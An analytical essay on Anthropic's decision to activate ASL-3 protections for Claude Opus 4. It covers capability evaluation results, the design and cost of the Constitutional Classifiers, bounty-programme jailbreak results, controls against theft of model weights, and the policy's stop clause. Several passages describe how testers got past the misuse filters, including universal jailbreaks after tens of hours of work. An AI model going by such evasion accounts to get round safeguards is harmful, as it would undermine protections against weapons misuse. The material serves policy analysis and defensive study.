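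Scores on other tests no longer helped to rule out ASL-3. On multiple-choice questions about virology, human experts averaged 22.1%, and all three Claude models scored higher. On four tests of laboratory skill, Opus 4 matched or beat the human level on three but fell well below it on the fourth, which involved interpreting figures. In its assessment of Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already called this set of tests saturated in that sense.

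The main results compare as follows:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | About 2.1 (1.53 under the later rubric) | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Planning trial, average score with the model | 80% indicates ASL-3 | 50% and 57% | 42% | 63% |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 69.7% | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
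| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 (later given as 18) | 17 | 17 |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed line | ASL-3 not warranted | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in some parts |

Sonnet 3.7's virology score of 69.7% is not directly comparable with the other two. Sonnet 4 scored 55%, but Anthropic found it slightly better than Sonnet 3.7 at these tasks when it tested them together.

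Tests are required to get as much out of a model as an attacker could. On the first virology task, the finished models, which had safety training, did better than the versions Anthropic had removed it from. Removing safety training is supposed to reveal hidden ability, but it can evidently reduce ability too. A developer that tested only the versions without safety training would have underestimated these models.

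Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. An outside expert spent two days testing whether the model could help specialists develop new biological threats, and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. The models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tests, and some of the higher scores on the other two came from looking up existing answers. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, which Anthropic treated as only weak evidence. These results are less precise than the word "confidently" in Anthropic's conclusion might suggest, but most show little change from Sonnet 3.7.

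The thresholds for automating AI research did not force the decision either. Every Anthropic researcher in an internal survey agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague on its own. CBRN-3 was therefore the only threshold in the policy that could have required ASL-3.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 because it had improved on Sonnet 3.7 by much less than Opus 4 had. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was well under the limit, and Deloitte's specialists found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern.

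The virology results do not fit that description well. Sonnet 4 scored above the 50% rule-out line on both tasks, a result that calls for further evaluation under Anthropic's own scheme. Anthropic said only that the model remained below the rule-in line. But to meet a rule-out standard, the company must show that a model lacks the capability, and a score below the rule-in line does not show that. The planning trial also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

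Greenblatt questioned this clearance shortly after the release. He was quite sceptical that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4, or for other models weaker than Opus 4, once it accounted for the tools and methods a realistic attacker could add. He pointed out that models already substantially outperformed virology experts on some of the best available tests, and he thought the risk was generally very poorly understood.

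His doubt also applies to some extent to Sonnet 3.7. The groups it assisted had averaged 50% and 57%, and its virology score neither ruled ASL-3 in nor out. Yet Anthropic found the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A strict reader could have applied the rule-out standard to Sonnet 3.7 some months before Anthropic applied it to Opus 4.

The case for Anthropic's decision is that a rule-out standard cannot require certainty. Every model that can answer questions about biology gives a novice some help, so all of them would fail such a standard. The uplift figures and the experts' reports did distinguish Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. But Anthropic also had an interest in clearing Sonnet 4, because doing so spared it from applying the new protections to a second model. The published results don't show that this interest decided the outcome, though they do show that the standard left Anthropic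 room to judge how much doubt was acceptable.

### What "precautionary" meant

Anthropic called the ASL-3 release a "precautionary, provisional action", which could suggest that the company went beyond its rules. Its account partly supports this reading. Anthropic says it decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and to start refining them early.

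By the time of the release, however, Anthropic had test results. It wrote in the system card that its evaluations could not conclusively rule out ASL-3 capabilities, and that this "led to" the precautionary decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examines whether the tests supported the activation, quotes a firmer statement from Anthropic that it has "determined that clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under Section 3.3 of the policy, that finding requires Anthropic to upgrade to ASL-3.

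The policy's wording helps explain the confusion. In the footnote that anticipates a long period of uncertainty, Anthropic describes being unable to rule out the risk to its satisfaction and says it will therefore "choose" to implement the safeguards. The main text requires it to implement them. If Anthropic thinks of compliance as a choice, it may sincerely describe a required upgrade as a precaution.

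There are three ways to describe what happened, and they support different conclusions about whether thresholds ever trigger.

Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, and its evidence does not establish that it had. Every plan in the trial contained critical errors, and the model performed poorly in some key parts of the process while improving in others. The appendix's wording, which includes an "or", makes the case for a crossing somewhat stronger than the short definition does, but one virology score above 80% is not enough on its own to establish it. If Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, the threshold would have triggered when the danger arrived, and the claim that thresholds never trigger would be false.

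The claim is also false if Anthropic instead tried and failed to show that the model was safely below the threshold, because the policy covers this situation and Anthropic followed it. On this description, Anthropic activated the protections because it was uncertain about the model's capabilities, without proof that the model had reached the threshold. Allowing uncertainty to trigger protections makes activation more likely, because tests become harder to interpret as models improve, but it also makes activation depend on how candid the company is about what it doesn't know.

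The third possibility is that Anthropic volunteered, as it implied by calling the decision proactive in its announcement. Someone who believes that thresholds never trigger could then reply that the company merely did what it wanted. A commenter on Greenblatt's criticism suspected that scaling policies serve partly to advertise how powerful a model has become, and a voluntary activation would suit that purpose. The threshold would still have triggered, but a voluntary step would be very weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves when a threshold requires something the company does not want to do.

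The second description fits the evidence best. Even if Anthropic had not finished its assessment, as it maintained, it could not have released Opus 4 under ASL-2. Version 2.2 allows a release if the model is far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 is appropriate, or if Anthropic has put ASL-3 in place and confirmed that the model is far enough from the next thresholds. An unfinished assessment does not meet the first condition. So on 22 May, Anthropic could either release the model under ASL-3 or delay it until the tests were conclusive.

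Anthropic did prepare early by choice. But one of its reasons was that the rule might soon require the protections, so the early start may itself have been an effect of the rule.

The decision was provisional in that Anthropic had kept the option of returning to ASL-2. This is consistent with the rule-out standard, under which a company can lift the extra protections once later evidence lets it rule out the need for them.

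### What later evidence shows about the threshold

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his February 2026 post, he wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Despite significant effort in the nine months since, he added, "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either."

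Karnofsky took this as a lesson about scaling policies in general. The framework he had helped METR develop assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line, early enough for a company to hold back and late enough for governments to take the danger seriously. He now expected models to spend a long time in a wide grey zone, where it was no longer possible to show that risks were low but not yet possible to show that they were high. This view supported his case for a less rigid policy, but his account of the evidence is consistent with the mixed results that Anthropic published in May 2025.

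For the thresholds above CBRN-3, Karnofsky had also felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. An unclear result at CBRN-3 was much less of a threat to the company because ASL-3 was achievable. That may be partly why Anthropic could be so open about its doubts in May 2025.

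Karnofsky mentioned one effort to settle the matter, a "well-resourced randomized controlled trial" whose results were forthcoming, but did not name it. In the same month, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of procedures than those with only the internet, although they did somewhat better on several individual tasks.

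This may well be the trial that Karnofsky meant. The timing and design fit, and Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it was funding longer studies of laboratory skill and the practical know-how that people gain only by doing the work. But Karnofsky didn't give the trial's size or name its researchers, and he called the results forthcoming in the same month that Hong and colleagues published theirs, so the match is unconfirmed. Because his remark and their paper may describe the same trial, they can't be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

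The laboratory trial is better evidence than the planning trials in two respects. It had many more participants, and it tested whether they could do the work, not just write a plan for it. Its result lowers the probability that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 in May 2025. It does not rule out a crossing, because the threshold is defined for attackers with funding and up to a year, and a trial that finds no significant difference can still miss a modest one. CBRN-3 also measures help relative to the internet of 2023, while the trial measured it relative to what the control group could find online in a later year.

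Anthropic's assessments of later models remain similarly cautious. The company considered Claude Sonnet 5, though not its most capable model, to be of limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. It was less certain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already had the expertise.

If Opus 4 never crossed CBRN-3, the activation was a false alarm in the sense that the model lacked the capability the protections guard against. The rule-out standard allows for false alarms so that protections don't have to wait for proof of that capability. A false alarm would still be evidence against the claim that thresholds never trigger, and perhaps stronger evidence than a true alarm, since Anthropic would have applied the protections when the danger they were meant for had not arrived.

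## The protections added and what they cost

A company might adopt cheap or long-planned measures whatever its policy required, so the cost of the ASL-3 protections is relevant to whether the threshold was binding. The new measures against misuse were expensive and unusual for the time, but most of those against theft of the model weights were ordinary good practice in computer security.

### How the misuse filters work

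Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could defeat that training with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that when the company first promised to meet the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic made these its main target because it reasoned that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months, and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. The protections are therefore not designed to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, though they often do.

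The main new protection is Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to detect and block a narrow range of harmful text passing between the user and Claude. Anthropic's staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that might be legitimate but relate to the threat. In a published chemistry example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is prohibited.

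A model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and trains the classifiers on the results. When the threat changes, staff can edit the list and generate new examples. The list includes permitted uses because a classifier trained only on prohibited chemistry tends to block all chemistry.

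The first generation used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read Claude's answer as it appeared on the screen. The second could not wait for the end of the answer, so after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gradually shifted its training towards the highest estimate so far. If *qᵢ* is the estimate after token *i*, the score after token *t* is

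*pₜ* = max(*q₁*, *q₂*, …, *qₜ*).

When the score passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Using the maximum score suits this job because the system cannot undo a decision to stop. A lower limit catches more dangerous answers but also interrupts more harmless ones, so Anthropic has to decide how much it is willing to annoy customers for a given level of protection.

### What the filters cost

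Anthropic's first prototype was robust but unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about CBRN weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

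An improved version of the classifiers, trained to block chemical weapons information, blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts. The same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

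Sharma and colleagues concluded that this overhead was low enough for the system to be practical to deploy. A year later, another Anthropic team wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the same overhead had limited the system's viability, and described a successor that greatly reduced it.

The successor screens in two stages. The first is a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. Only exchanges that look suspicious go to a separate classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. If *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of traffic sent to the second, the average cost of screening an exchange is

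*c₁* + *f c₂*.

With *c₁* close to zero and *f* at about 5.5%, most of the added compute is eliminated. The second stage checks each exchange that the first stage flags, so a mistaken flag usually doesn't lead to a refusal.

| System | Weapons covered | Effect on ordinary traffic | Computing cost | Result of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN | About 44% refused | High | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
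| Improved version, January 2025 | Chemical | Refusals up 0.38 points | 23.7% added | 95% of automated attempts blocked |
| "Last generation", as retested for the 2026 paper | CBRN | 0.073% refused | Baseline for the next row | 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, four of them universal |
| Successor, January 2026 | CBRN | 0.050% refused | 3.5% of the last generation's | One serious failure in 198,000 attempts, not universal |

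The January 2025 figures are out of date. If the earlier figure of 23.7% is a fair baseline, the successor adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model. Most of the fall in refusals seems to have come before the successor, since the last-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues retested already had a refusal rate of 0.073%, although the systems covered different subjects. They measured the successor's refusal rate on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025.

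The evidence that the successor is also harder to defeat is weaker than it appears from the table. At the last generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average. If failures occur independently, there is still about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Attackers found no universal jailbreak in some 1,700 hours, which is encouraging, but specialists outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

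Anthropic gave no such figures for Opus 4 in May 2025. It said only that it expected "moderate compute overhead" and that it had cut false alarms significantly since the research phase. The filters still made its flagship product more expensive to run and slightly worse for some paying customers, especially biologists.

### What counted as robust

Version 2.2 of the policy required protections that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It did not specify how many hours of such attempts the protections had to withstand or what failure rate was acceptable. Anthropic interpreted the requirement to mean that it should identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. The company acknowledged that a stricter reader might demand protection against unlikely routes too, or safeguards that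 never fail, but argued that the burden of such measures would be out of proportion to their benefit.

This reading allowed a narrow filter. CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the live classifiers at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the others, for which Opus 4 still had its refusal training and the other ASL-2 measures. The narrow scope is defensible if novices stood to gain most in biology, and it kept refusals down. It also somewhat supports the critic's 2023 prediction that companies would choose the strongest standard they could already meet, although the classifiers took far more work than that prediction implies.

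The best evidence of robustness came from systems that Anthropic did not deploy. In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic warned that the live classifiers might be easier to defeat because they were smaller models and it wanted them to raise fewer false alarms.

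Anthropic also tested the classifiers it was preparing to release, which blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system. The bounty testers had designed those attacks against an early version, though, and people attacking the new classifiers directly would adapt.

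Anthropic ran a small trial to test whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups, and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model and a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems.

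The trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it tested only one jailbreak. Still, it supports Anthropic's point that a jailbreak that gets past a filter can make the model much less useful, so counting successful jailbreaks overstates how much help an attacker gets.

### Monitoring, repair and exemptions

Anthropic expected the filters to fail some of the time. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At the upper end, that is more than 70 days a year. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic notices and repairs failures.

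Anthropic looks for jailbreaks in several ways. Slower, more accurate classifiers examine stored conversations, so they can't interrupt an answer but can reveal jailbreaks that the live filters missed. A bug bounty programme pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic calculated that the top payment would be worth $520 an hour to a skilled person who needed 50 hours. Outside contractors also search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access credentials.

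Anthropic repairs a failure by having a language model write many variations on the reported attack and training a new classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier attacks on the prototype, training on the first half cut the attacks' success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

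A filter that blocks a fifth of advanced biology questions would be a serious nuisance to a research laboratory. Anthropic therefore exempts some customers after manually checking that they are legitimate organisations, follow basic security practices and have kept to the company's rules. It continues to monitor them and can switch the filter back on. Exemptions reduce the commercial cost of the protections, but an attacker could steal an exempt customer's credentials to get around the filter. This is one reason the contractors look for stolen credentials.

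### How outsiders judged the protection

In a 2026 reply to Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka objected to counting any of this as a success. He believed that someone willing to spend roughly ten hours could jailbreak any model for a particular question, and that ten hours is a tiny fraction of the time needed to build a biological weapon. He thought the filters were at most a slight inconvenience to a serious attacker. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong.

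One of Habryka's examples turned out to concern a chemical weapon, which the filters did not yet cover. The outside testers responsible for it apologised for overlooking the footnote that said so. But they had later got past the biology filter after about 40 hours of work, using a method that worked on a range of questions. They reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it. Habryka also mentioned that Britain's AI Security Institute had produced a universal jailbreak after many months of work.

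These results are compatible with Anthropic's claim that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find. They are less reassuring about the attackers CBRN-3 describes, who have funding and up to a year, and so could afford 40 hours of skilled work. Anthropic answers that such a group would have to find a jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other testers did, then use it for weeks without being noticed. Another commenter similarly argued that someone who sends many failed requests while searching for a jailbreak is easier to catch.

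The disagreement depends largely on how much help an attacker needs. An attacker who needs weeks of advice will probably lose access when Anthropic repairs the filter, but one who can get a good plan in a day or two and then work alone may not. Anthropic admitted it could not be confident how likely the second case was, and left it out of its main analysis.

### Protecting the weights

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. It described many of them as established practices at other security-conscious organisations. For instance, company computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review.

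Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone. Approved access expires automatically.

The other control, which Anthropic considered more unusual and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. The weights of a large model are an enormous file, so a slow connection makes them take much longer to steal. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in 100 seconds at ten gigabytes a second, but would need almost 28 hours at ten megabytes a second. The delay gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block it.

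Those numbers are only an illustration, since Anthropic published neither the size of its weights nor its limits on outgoing data. In May 2025 it called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. It was also still working to reduce exceptions to its controls. Anthropic had declared the security standard met while the limits, its most distinctive measure, were unfinished. This was consistent with its policy, which listed the expected kinds of control but did not require limits on outgoing data.

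The policy did include one number: it expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic reported 5.2%. A company might well end up just above the minimum whether it staffed its security team to meet the target, counted "security-adjacent" jobs generously, or would have had the same team anyway.

The attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop included Anthropic employees who had no access to systems that process the model weights and could not request it. Shortly before the release, Anthropic had changed the standard to exclude employees who had such access or could request it. The controls may well make theft harder for those employees too, but the standard did not require this.

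### Would Anthropic have done it anyway?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, for the uses it was most worried about, without something very much like the policy. He said that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

Besides inventing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into its products and make them run cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints, decide on exemptions and get partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thought that without a stated company goal, only some of them would have taken the work seriously, and the protection would have been weak.

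He was "pretty uncertain" that the result justified the effort, and he conceded that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time. His doubts make it a little more plausible that the company would not have chosen to do the work without the rule. They are consistent with the claim that the rule bound on safeguards, because a rule can make a company use its resources poorly.

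Karnofsky had worked on scaling policies for years, so he had reasons to credit Anthropic's policy with results. But he was writing to explain why it needed replacing, and was open about where he thought it had failed.

In a footnote to their January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues wrote that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. This was four months before the activation, so Anthropic did not invent the connection in May to make its rule look effective. But the footnote can't show that the research depended on the policy. Jailbreaks embarrass AI companies, so Anthropic had good reason to study them under any policy.

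Commercial motives explain the research better than they explain the deployment. A company worried mainly about its reputation could have chosen a lighter filter to stop casual users from getting shocking answers to post online. It would have had much less reason to pay for a system meant to withstand dozens of hours of expert attack on a subject few customers ask about, and to accept the resulting refusals.

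Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, even though Anthropic had the same reputation at stake and had already tried the classifiers on the model's predecessor in a bounty programme. Evidently Anthropic was not going to give every new model the full protections by default. But Sonnet 4 was also weaker at biology than Opus 4, and a careful company with no written policy might also have treated the two models differently.

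Evidence from other developers would be more independent, but there is little of it. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that filters of this kind were not yet standard, and that well-known universal jailbreaks worked on most AI models without them. If so, other companies had similar commercial reasons to prevent a weapons scandal but had not adopted such filters as standard. But this is Anthropic's own description of its competitors, and the company had an interest in appearing ahead of them.

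A clean comparison would need a developer with equally capable models and no safety thresholds, but by 2025 most leading companies had their own safety policies. OpenAI had one and also introduced a two-stage biology filter in 2025, which suggests that Anthropic might soon have added something similar without its rule. In that case, the rule mainly led Anthropic to add the protections sooner and perhaps to make them stronger. The rule would still count as binding on safeguards in May 2025, though its effect might have lasted months rather than years.

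The case that the policy led to the new protections is weaker for security. Anthropic had discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, two months before it issued the first version of the policy, so that idea, at least, did not come from the policy. Many of the other controls were standard elsewhere, and a company with such valuable weights had strong reasons to adopt them even without the policy. Habryka made roughly this argument in 2023.

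Karnofsky nevertheless thought that the policy had "galvanized a concerted effort". He believed it had made security capacity grow faster, drawn more attention to the model weights and certainly led to more work on limiting outgoing data. He considered only the faster growth in security capacity clearly good. He worried that Anthropic had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

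Karnofsky also described confusion within Anthropic about what the standard required. Some people believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Others had a lower target that didn't cover such insiders, and Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably met it even without measures like the limits on outgoing data. If he was right, those limits, the most distinctive security measure, went beyond what the rule required, and part of the policy's effect came from people trying to meet a stricter standard than the one in force.

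The threshold was probably binding for safeguards against misuse. It probably also sped up some security work and redirected some, but most of the security controls would have made sense without it.

Karnofsky thought the policy had this effect mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. Fear of a pause, he thought, mattered less. Anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance from colleagues and might have to answer to senior staff. He had an interest in believing this, since the new version of the policy kept the public goals and dropped the commitment to stop.

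## The stop clause and why it was not reached

Section 6.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, determines how much of a threat a pause was to the company in May 2025. It covers a model that needs ASL-3 protections Anthropic cannot put in place immediately. Anthropic promises to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. A pause is one way to do that, but the company expected to need one rarely.

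### What the clause required

Anthropic's duties depended on which of the two standards it had failed to meet:

| Missing standard | First resort | If that fails | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment (misuse) | Interim measures, such as blocking some answers, passing one subject to a weaker model, or making automated monitoring more sensitive | Withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold until the standard is met | None |
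| Security (theft) | Interim measures, such as keeping the weights in an isolated, single-purpose network that meets the ASL-3 standard | Delete the weights | Pause training of any model at least as capable until the standard is met |

Interim measures had to give the same assurance as the missing standard, but be faster or simpler to put in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve them without the consent of the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but had to share their plan with both. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed least for customers.

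Anthropic called a failure of interim measures an "unlikely event" and wrote that "stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary". This is believable for misuse, because a company that can't accurately filter dangerous biology answers can block all biology answers. That would inconvenience biologists but require no new research.

The clause required a pause in training only once the new model matched the effective compute of the model that needed protecting. In a hypothetical case, a company's best existing model needs protecting, and a 120-day training run will end at four times that model's effective compute. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the run matches the existing model after 120/4 = 30 days. The company does not have to pause if it meets the security standard within those 30 days.

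In footnote 13, Anthropic added that meeting the security standard was enough for training to continue, even if it had not met the deployment standard. Presumably this is because a model still in training has no customers to misuse it, so the main danger is theft. But Anthropic's deployment standards also cover use by its own staff. A company following this clause could keep training more capable models for years while failing to build adequate misuse protections.

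Under the stop clause, only meeting the full security standard would end a training pause, and Anthropic did not mention interim measures there. On a literal reading, the isolated network would have let the company keep its weights but not resume training. Anthropic could have disputed that reading, since the policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolve unintentional ambiguities.

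### The pause in version 1.0

The original 2023 policy put the pause much earlier in the sequence. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training or to wait a long time between training a model and releasing it.

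If a test gave a warning during training and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause the run before analysing the risk. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level of risk, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

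Anthropic tried to design its tests to prevent this last case. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and Anthropic would repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If *E* is the warning level, the danger level is 6*E*. In the worst case, a model is just below *E* at one test and almost at 4*E* by the next. Its effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 6*E*/4*E* = 1.5 before it became dangerous, which left some room to stop.

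Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold buffer because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. By version 2.2, the company would look for a substitute protection before stopping anything. But the later text also committed Anthropic to deleting weights it could not protect, a choice version 1.0 had left to executives. As in version 1.0, training depended on security measures, and release depended on measures against misuse.

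Williams and Freund summarise the commitment that Anthropic removed from its policy in 2026 as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. This describes version 1.0 of the policy better than version 2.2, which let Anthropic rely on interim measures if a model reached the threshold before the required protections were in place.

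The amendment of 14 May 2025 changed which thieves the security had to guard against, but seems to have left the stop clause unchanged. The executive summary of version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until then, contains the clause in the same words.

### Opus 4's route past the clause

Section 6.2 never applied to Opus 4. Anthropic treated the model as needing ASL-3, judged that the company had met both standards, and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. Section 6.1 then allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 and continue training more capable models.

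The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the protections were good enough. For the deployment standard, Anthropic wrote a detailed report that drew partly on tests it had "recently performed" on versions of the filters intended for release. These and earlier tests revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had a remedy for each. For the security standard, Anthropic was satisfied even though its limits on outgoing data were still preliminary.

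A stricter judge might have found one of the standards unmet, which would have triggered section 6.2. Under the policy, Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent testing and promised to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. But no outsider had to agree that the protections were adequate before the company released a model.

The journalist Billy Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), reported that Anthropic was still finalising its safety measures earlier in May. Opus 4 must have been largely or wholly trained by then. If the unfinished measures included security, Anthropic trained the model before its ASL-3 security was complete. Version 1.0 would have forbidden that once a test had given a warning. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security only once Anthropic determined that the model needed ASL-3, so a late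 determination also postponed the deadline.

### If security had been late

If Anthropic had met the deployment standard by 22 May but not the security standard, its executives would first have looked for an interim measure. The company's own example of such a measure, an isolated network, would have protected the weights, but a model that serves the public cannot easily run on a network cut off from the outside. Without an equally strong alternative, they would have had to hold Opus 4 back. If they could not secure even an isolated copy, the policy would have required them to delete the weights of the company's best model, though that outcome is hard to imagine.

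Anthropic could still have released Sonnet 4, which needed only ASL-2. It could also have kept training a larger model until it matched Opus 4's capabilities. If the security work had been a few weeks late, the company would have released its flagship late but perhaps lost no training time.

Late misuse classifiers would have been much less of a problem. They were the more expensive and unusual part of the ASL-3 work, but Anthropic could have crudely substituted for them by passing biology questions to Sonnet 4. It could then have released Opus 4 on schedule for everything else and carried on training. Security was therefore the only standard that could realistically have delayed the company for long.

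Anthropic had another option if its security measures were late, because it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. More testing might have produced a good enough case that the model was safely below the threshold to release it under ASL-2. With the flagship model's release delayed, Anthropic's staff would have had a strong motive to find that case persuasive. The rule-out standard made this harder by requiring positive evidence, but the same staff would have judged that evidence.

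Whether Anthropic would have waited is disputed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of scaling policies. He did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that the policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because its leaders would change the policy if they didn't think a pause was a good idea. A defender replied that the text had stated the conditions very clearly, and that the power to change them was a separate complaint. The defender is right about the text, but the critic's point matters more for predicting what Anthropic would have done.

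Even so, a short delay and a long pause test a company's resolve differently. Karnofsky was mainly worried about the higher thresholds, where he thought meeting the requirements could take years. Delaying a release by three weeks would do a company much less harm. Rewriting the policy was also slow. Anthropic adopted the new version a year after Karnofsky started pushing for it in February 2025. If Anthropic had needed only a few more weeks to meet the requirements, waiting might well have been easier than removing the stop clause, and slightly changing the security standard could have been easier still.

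### Release on the later of two dates

A company that keeps to a rule of this kind can release a model only when both the model and its protections are ready. If the model is ready on date *M* and the protections on date *P*, the release date is

*R* = max(*M*, *P*),

and the rule delays the release by max(0, *P* − *M*). If the company has an acceptable interim measure ready on date *I*, the release date becomes max(*M*, min(*P*, *I*)). Interim measures can therefore shorten a delay but never lengthen one.

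Imagine that a company has its protections ready on 1 June and its model ready on 10 June, and releases the model that day. The rule causes no delay. Three quite different histories could have led to this result (all the dates are invented):

| History | Work the standard requires | Work begins | Protections ready | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preparation | 150 days | 2 January | 1 June | 10 June |
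| Undemanding standard | 20 days | 12 May | 1 June | 10 June |
| Standard lowered in time | 150 days, until the company drops the last 49 | 20 February | 1 June instead of 20 July | 10 June instead of 20 July |

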